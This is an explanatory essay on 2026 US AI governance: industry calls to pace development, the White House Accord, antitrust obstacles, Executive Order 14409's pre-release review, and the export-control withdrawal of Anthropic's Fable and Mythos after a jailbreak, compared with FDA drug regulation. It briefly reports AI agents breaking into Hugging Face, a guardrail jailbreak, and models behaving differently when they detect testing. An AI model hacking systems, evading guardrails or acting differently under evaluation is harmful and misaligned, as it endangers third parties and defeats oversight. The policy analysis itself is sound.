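On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI development that AI systems largely carry out themselves. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and eventually more than 1,300. Amodei signed, as did two of Anthropic's other co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

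The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to do so immediately, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that companies were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, like the two-firm example. OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to pace AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

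People inside these companies are well placed to know how much pressure they are under. They also risked little by signing, since the letter committed no company to anything, and a firm can easily say "we would slow down if everybody did" if it expects that nobody will.

IFP, a think tank, examined the letter's reasoning. It found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research, although the evidence that this is already speeding up progress is mixed. Anthropic's own measurements suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend, but as of August, the research group Epoch AI had seen no recent acceleration in its independent tests. IFP could not rule out the letter's other two claims, that such automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, but found that they rest more on qualitative argument. It also complained that "pacing"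 is vague enough to cover many policies.

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed three steps, which Alberto summarises in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries and, eventually, some international coordination that includes China. A company can take in evaluators on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do, but the other two steps need the cooperation of rivals or governments.

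Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei on the same day. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. As far as press accounts show, none of the three executives named a date or a limit on capability in those first replies.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not endorse the idea. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reported his argument that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. He distinguished giving up on building better cars from refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. His statement in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns gives his argument some support. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face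 used a model that was not on sale, so customers could not have refused to buy it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The companies did reach a joint agreement on 29 September, but it had nothing to do with slowing down. Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company promised four layers of control:

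1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has any problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

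The first layer includes a promise that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That promise is fairly obviously a response to the summer's break-ins. The controls begin during training, so they also apply to unreleased models.

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the Accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, and Gan adds that they set no penalties and did not promise to publish the results. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that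 nobody knows which agency should judge whether a company has kept its word, or what would count as breaking it.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Zuckerberg, who had not endorsed Amodei's slowdown, called the Accord a significant positive step. Companies can agree on audits more easily than on speed, since a company can hire an auditor without falling behind its rivals. Judging by Gan's model, the audits could still make the race less dangerous.

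It is also unclear how voluntary such agreements are. According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's task force on the subject, said the administration would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". The institute suspects jawboning, in which officials use threats to obtain what no law requires. If it is right, even the Accord is not a clear example of firms restraining themselves by choice.

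### Why competition law gets in the way

The Sherman Act, the founding US competition law, prohibits agreements between rivals that restrain trade, so a joint slowdown can look like a cartel. Courts generally condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering the parties' reasons. They judge many other joint arrangements by a "rule of reason", weighing the damage to competition against any benefit to it.

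Safety arguments do not fit easily into that test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that courts may not consider whether competition itself is good or bad. An AI company that defended a slowdown by saying racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

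On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want to represent subscribers across the country, and argue that subscriptions would be worth less if models improved more slowly. As evidence, they cite the executives' replies to Amodei on 12 September and the employees' letter from July. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lawyer says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies govern its safety.

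The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement. Public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of one, particularly when the essay asks the government to mediate or "at least enable" talks between the companies. But even a failed lawsuit can be a deterrent, because it makes the companies' lawyers nervous about the next meeting.

Specialists disagree about when companies can legally agree to slow their releases. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its intention. He thinks the companies would have been legally safer if they had talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases only as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases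 output in the end. He would defend it under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits a limit on competition that supports a legitimate joint project.

The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A slowdown would be an agreement to provide more protection, not less, but the case is still a reason for care with the Accord, whose signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. If each of them treated the common standard as the most it had to do, the meetings would make their models less safe than competition would.

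American antitrust law is somewhat more permissive of agreements on standards than of agreements to slow development. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and to the development of standards. His model supports treating rules on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he adds that it does not prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, calls the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

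Each pause in the table was a decision that one company could lawfully make alone, without an antitrust exemption. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption "to begin the work", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A promise to stop if the others stop too is legally risky, even though such a promise could get firms out of a race they all dislike. Congress could remove the risk by exempting these promises, or by limiting every company directly, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

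### How far the record supports the premise

AI companies have sometimes held back even while racing each other. OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to launch, and Anthropic postponed training its next one, though neither had a binding agreement that its rivals would do the same.

But the completed pauses of the summer lasted weeks, and the companies' written policies are weakest where competition is strongest. Anthropic promises to wait if it is far ahead or if its rivals are careful too, but has reserved the right to continue otherwise. This is close to what the models of racing predict, and it is hard to explain if competition has no effect on caution.

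It is harder to measure how much competition has reduced the companies' caution, because nobody can observe how long OpenAI or Anthropic would have waited without rivals. The companies were also under outside pressure. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Some of their caution in the autumn may have been an attempt to avoid something worse. The public record is also skewed, because a company has good reason to announce a pause and to keep quiet about a test it skipped.

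How much the premise matters therefore depends on how long a delay safety requires. If a few weeks of extra testing and better security are usually enough, the leading firms have shown they can sometimes provide them, though a careless competitor might not. If making a model safe takes a year, nothing the leading firms did in 2026 suggests that any of them would wait that long while a rival kept going.

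## How the United States government came to review models before release

Before June 2026, the US government tested frontier models only under agreements with their developers. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing body) and its predecessor since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

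The government wanted more control once AI models became very good at hacking. In April, Anthropic announced it would give its new model, Mythos, only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread. Until then, the administration had wanted fewer rules for AI companies, according to Geo News' *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026).

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

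President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of the order is about defending computer systems against attack, but section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a review of new AI models. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review has four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for how well AI models can hack. They also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
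2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that specialises in communications and codes, decides whether a particular model has reached the threshold, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. A developer can ask about a model that is still in development.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The access comes with rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
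4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get the model early, so that it can help protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

Taking part is voluntary, and the process gives the government no power to refuse a release. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

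The access period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the first partners get the model, not when the public does. The order sets no waiting period between the partner and public releases, and no procedure for a model that turns out to be dangerous. It covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. A model that a company used only internally might never reach the third step, because the access period is counted back from a planned release.

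A developer that disagrees with the NSA has little recourse. Tillipman points out that the director can designate a model even if its developer hasn't asked, that officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and that the order creates no rights a company could enforce in court. She accepts that the tests should stay secret, since developers could otherwise prepare their models for them. But she objects to keeping the standard secret too, and would rather have CAISI publish one, with the NSA adding the classified details in an annex.

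### How 90 days became 30

A May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with each covered model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House invited technology executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign the order, then cancelled the ceremony hours before it began. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly called to object. Opponents complained most loudly in public that a review would slow American developers in the race with China, but Tillipman also describes a narrower legal concern, that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. Trump said he stopped the signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing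 AI models remains hidden*.

He signed a revised version twelve days later, with a review of 30 days instead of 90. BGR found only one other notable change in the section, which added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. The draft had already included the disclaimer about licensing. The opponents therefore got the review greatly shortened but not removed.

Thirty days may be too short to find every dangerous ability, since some of GPT-4's reportedly took two months to emerge. The leading companies welcomed the shorter version. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

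### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued a far stronger directive under a different law. It concerned Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those guardrails before the launch without finding a universal way to break them.

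A researcher at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the guardrails, and Amazon's chief executive reported it to officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account given by Sacks, who said the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the technique consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed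 had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Outsiders could not easily judge between these accounts, because the government had given Anthropic its evidence only verbally.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The department told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. By midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for all users, according to the R Street Institute.

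Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos again. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable remained unavailable until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

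In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on standards and releases. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes Lutnick's letter, which extends the commitment on standards and releases to "future models". The dispute over two existing models therefore gave the government a say, but not a veto, in how Anthropic would release later ones.

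### How an export control reached American users

Export controls restrict what American companies may send abroad, but they can also cause people in the United States to lose access to an AI model, partly because of the rule on "deemed exports". Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country.

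The Commerce Department can also tell a single company, in a private letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal website.

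The June letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so the only sure way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone. The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable, and a company that had checked its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thought the legal basis plausible, but he was writing before the letter became public. Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a more sceptical reading of the two provisions that Commerce cited:

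- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. The letter covered foreigners from every country, and it did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That may well describe Mythos, but it does not settle whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

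The legal dispute is mostly about the second problem. A Fable user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it.

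The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The government could also reply, a possibility Rozenshtein raised, that some answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained what someone needed to build a hacking tool. However, the letter named the models rather than particular answers.

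A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the letter on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. If a court accepts the sceptics' argument, Commerce could probably still stop foreigners from receiving a model's weights, but it would need a new law to stop them from using the model over the internet.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI launched a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on the day Commerce let some organisations use Mythos again. Altman said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. The preview went to about 20 vetted partners, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

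OpenAI had already judged the model safe enough for wider release. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the strongest version found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. This put it below the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework.

CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the broad launch.

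No published order required OpenAI to wait. The company said a limited preview was the best route to a broad release within weeks, but that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

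The GPT-5.6 review also differed from the one in the executive order. Officials were still writing the framework, and decisions were being made "on a case-by-case basis", according to Mint's *OpenAI set for broad GPT-5.6 rollout after US govt nod*. Under the order, the government examines a model before trusted partners receive it, and there is no review before the public launch. With GPT-5.6, the government delayed the public launch when partners already had the model.

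### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and the White House confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August, hours before officials were due to brief the leading companies, that those companies had not yet seen the final version's details.

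The document as a whole does not appear to be classified. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. Only developers and researchers who need the criteria for covered models and the testing method receive them. Some of this secrecy has a reason, because a detailed account of the tests could help hackers as well as developers. The case for withholding from the public which steps a company must take, or how long they last, seems weaker. Semafor pointed out that a company that was not at the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme it had not read.

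The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had read it and whether participating companies could still share their models with foreign governments. The last point matters because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models before release.

Neither the companies nor the government have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, as CBS News noted. This makes it hard to follow how the government has handled later models. Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process had been "productive". OpenAI began rolling the model out on 3 September, so the review evidently did not stop it. Models released between October and December may have been reviewed without the public knowing.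 As far as press accounts show, the best-known delays of those months, to GPT-6.1 Astra and to Anthropic's next training run, were the companies' own decisions.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the White House Accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on advanced AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, during Trump's first term, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

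The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

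The task force has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government's role should be. It is also reviewing how agencies learn about AI-related hacks and jailbreaks, which was a weak point in June, when the government apparently relied on a call from Amazon.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the task force adopted a charter and asked the president's science and technology council to study three areas. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The executive order had covered only the first, so the government may be preparing to look at more than hacking.

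Clayton does not want to slow AI development. In a television interview in September, he rejected a pause and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compared the government's approach to its early treatment of aviation, when it promoted flying and safety together. American aviation regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft, so the comparison may imply more government control than he intended.

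### Whether this is licensing

The administration says it does not license AI models. Companies volunteer for the review, and under section 3(c) the order cannot be read as creating mandatory licensing. According to Sacks, the export controls were a response to a single dangerous flaw that one company would not fix. The administration's description of the order is correct, since a company that released a covered model without telling anyone would not be violating it.

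The Center for American Progress replies that the order is only one of several steps. It accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do, because the government now sets the standards, helps choose the early users and tells companies when they may launch. It sees the Fable letter as a warning to every other developer and says OpenAI's acceptance of a limited preview two weeks later shows that the warning worked.

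Some of the administration's own statements support the critics. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Michael also reportedly threatened uncooperative companies with new export controls.

Tillipman instead expects government contracts to compel developers to submit their models for review. All the leading developers sell to the federal government or want to, and an agency can favour suppliers whose models have been through the review, or refuse to buy from anyone else. Contractors can then pass the requirement on to their own suppliers, so it may reach a developer that has never signed a federal contract. She cites a precedent in FedRAMP, a security review for cloud services that began as guidance to agencies, became a practical condition of selling to them, and was later written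 into law.

The companies had a recent reason to take the government's wishes seriously. Earlier in 2026, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and the government ordered agencies to stop using its products. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but other developers had seen that a dispute with the government could lose them its business.

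The critics are right that in June and July two companies could not launch a model widely until officials agreed. But two cases within a month, both involving large firms whose models were very good at hacking, are weak evidence of a general system. OpenAI said it waited because cooperation was the quickest way to a full launch. This is believable, but it does not fully answer the critics, because cooperation is the quickest way only if the government can otherwise cause a longer delay.

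The process may have been too disorderly to call licensing, since licensing rules normally apply to everyone and tell applicants what they have to show. The government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar abilities, and Anthropic's letter gave no details of the security concern. A company in that position has more freedom than one under a licensing law because it can launch without prior approval and risk the government intervening later. But it cannot find out beforehand what would satisfy the government, which leaves room for favouritism.

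Even on the night it lost its models, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress have since introduced bills to create such a process.

### How quickly the government acted

People who doubt that governments can keep up with AI usually have Congress in mind. The executive branch moved much faster in 2026.

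| Step | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing Fable and Mythos | Letter at 5:21 pm, 12 June | Both models off by midnight | Under 7 hours |
| Letting trusted organisations back into Mythos | 12 June | 26 June | 14 days |
| Lifting the controls on both models | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |
| Moving GPT-5.6 from preview to public launch | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |
| Writing the review framework | 2 June | 1 August | 60 days |

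Commerce could act within hours because it used an existing power and did not have to give its reasons first. A process with published reasons and a right to reply would take longer, though perhaps not by much, since courts can hear urgent cases within days. The speed also depended on Anthropic, which obeyed at once and ran the models on servers it controlled, whereas Commerce could not have recalled a model with open weights by sending the same letter.

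The decision took far longer to undo than to make. Going 18 days without Fable was a small loss if the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks believed, but if Anthropic was right, hundreds of millions of people lost access to it over a flaw that other models shared.

The Fable case also gives reason to doubt that review before release is enough. The US government had helped test Fable's guardrails in the weeks before the launch, but the jailbreak that alarmed it came from a customer's researcher after the launch. A longer review might have found it, but no test covers everything that millions of users will try. A government that wants to control dangerous models therefore also needs some power to act after they launch.

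## How a government gatekeeper can fail

A government that decides which AI models may be released can mistakenly approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. People notice bad approvals much more easily. If an approved model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, there are victims, a date and an official who signed the approval. If officials delay a model that would have helped a laboratory find a drug a month sooner, the patients who die in that month won't know that the drug could have been found earlier.

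Officials therefore have a reason to be too slow. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said in 1974 that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a new drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

Delay sometimes has visible victims. In 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency began to speed up its decisions on drugs for deadly diseases. In AI, the most visible victims of delay are large companies whose executives can call the president. In May 2026 their complaints apparently helped cut the planned review of new models from 90 days to 30. Officials who review AI models may fear the companies as much as they fear the public, so the bias towards delay is probably weaker than for drugs.

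### When a review is worth the wait

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is worth $0.5 billion a week to its developer and users together, so a four-week review costs them $2 billion. Suppose also that the model might cause $100 billion of harm, and that the review would prevent half of that harm on average. The expected benefit of the review is $50 billion times the chance of the harm, which exceeds the cost when that chance is above 2 ÷ 50, or 4 per cent.

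| Possible harm | Share the review prevents | Chance of harm above which a four-week review pays |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 50% | 40% |
| $100 billion | 10% | 20% |
| $100 billion | 50% | 4% |
| $1 trillion | 50% | 0.4% |

The table assumes every safe model comes out after four weeks. If officials wrongly held one safe model in ten for another 26 weeks, the average review would cost about $1.3 billion more, and the 4 per cent would rise to about 6.4 per cent.

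The case for holding back a model depends on how much its release would add to the chance of harm. If criminals can already do the same thing with a rival's model, holding this one back prevents very little. Kristian Stout makes a version of this argument in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). He thinks models get better at finding software flaws gradually, so each release may add less risk than Executive Order 14409 implies. If he is right, most releases would fail the 4 per cent test, and a government should review only models that are clearly more capable than those people can already use.

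### The record of drug approval

The best evidence on the two mistakes comes from drug regulation. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

The economist Sam Peltzman studied the effects of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). About 41 new drugs a year came out between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to estimate how many would have come out without the law, and found that the market did not explain the fall. He then looked for the law's benefits. If useless drugs had been common before 1962, doctors should have tried them and stopped prescribing them, but he found little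 sign of this. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

He probably blamed too much on the law. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were much looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. So regulation may have doubled the cost of a new American drug, while something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, had an even larger effect.

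In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on more reviewers, in return for review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the upper limit on the harm at 56,000 years of life, based on drugs that went through the faster system and later left the market for safety reasons. By these estimates, faster review saved far more years of life than it lost, but Congress had funded extra staff to speed up reviews and had kept the requirement for evidence.

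Deadlines can still cause harm. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third were later withdrawn or received a new boxed warning or a safety alert, and these events were more common among drugs approved close to the agency's deadline.

Government review has also prevented disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. Under that law an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market from 1960 by repeatedly asking its distributor for more data. Elsewhere the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Several thousand of them were in West Germany, which had less than a third of America's population.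 The United States had 17 known cases.

Kelsey blocked thalidomide before the 1962 law existed, so the case is evidence for a lighter kind of review than the one Peltzman criticised. But even the earlier law let her keep a drug off the market while she waited for answers. Executive Order 14409 gives reviewers no such power once their 30 days run out.

The drug evidence is only a rough guide to AI. A drug company can run a trial of one drug for one disease, and the FDA can check how many patients died. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested, so each week of AI review probably catches less. But each catch may be worth much more, because a bad model can harm people who never use it and nobody can recall open weights, whereas a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it and a recall stops the harm from spreading. Delay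 also takes up a larger share of an AI product's life, because a drug can sell for decades and a frontier model is out of date within months. The second difference strengthens the case for review, and the other two weaken it. Nobody has yet done for AI what Peltzman did for drugs, since the American review began only in June 2026 and most of its results are secret.

### What officials do not know

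In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that even clever, well-meaning central planners fail because they lack knowledge. Much of the knowledge needed to run an economy consists of details about particular times and places, scattered among millions of people, and no office can collect it all. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. Adam Thierer's case for letting markets discover what works is a modern version of this argument.

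Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, raised a similar objection to the June 2026 review. He argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission for a broad release. He predicted that officials would refuse every request because they had no standard to apply. He knew of no one in the administration with experience of frontier AI. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior officials fired him within days. The rest of its staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the crisis over Mythos.

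The prediction was too pessimistic. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks of its preview and finished a framework by August. But they kept the framework secret, so outsiders still cannot tell whether the reviewers know what they are looking for.

Hayek's argument is strongest where prices carry the missing information. The price of a subscription reflects how much customers value a model, but not how much danger it creates for strangers. Until someone tests a new model, the company may know little more about that danger than the government does. The government also knows some things that companies don't, such as what it has learned about foreign hackers. Ball accepts in Hyperdimensional that national-security agencies should go on testing models. The knowledge problem is therefore a better objection to officials choosing a model's first customers than to officials testing it, because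 knowledge of who would benefit most from early access is scattered in the way Hayek had in mind.

### Lost revenue and lost learning

Even a short delay in releasing a model is expensive for an AI company. Ball points out that developers earn back much of the cost of training a model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. The industry is also building data centres for $100 billion each, assuming it can sell to most of the world. If the government let only a hundred or so companies use the best models, much of that investment would lose its purpose, and Ball thinks a panic could spread to the makers of power equipment and batteries.

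This cost is smaller if every developer faces the same delay. If all new models arrive four weeks late, each model's replacement is late too, so each model still gets its full time at the frontier. The companies still lose some interest on the money they have spent, and they fall behind rivals outside the review, such as Chinese developers. A delay that hits only one company, as the June withdrawal did, costs that company much more.

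Ball's point about learning is harder to answer. He argues that nobody can work out good safeguards by thought alone, just as nobody could have designed modern computer security when software was new. Anthropic had released Fable with very strict guardrails, and he believed that watching millions of people use it would have shown the company which ones it could safely relax. The June jailbreak partly supports him, because it came to light only after the launch.

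A limited preview gives a company some of this experience, but 20 partners will find fewer problems than the public would. Ball also considers narrow access dangerous in itself. The few organisations that get a powerful model first are likely to be powerful already, and one of them is the government.

Learning from mistakes works well when a company can correct them. If a chatbot on the company's own servers gives bad legal advice, the company can fix it the next day. But it can't undo an epidemic that its model helped someone start. So Ball's argument is a good reason to release most models in stages, but a poor one for publishing the weights of a model that might enable that kind of harm.

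### Regulatory capture

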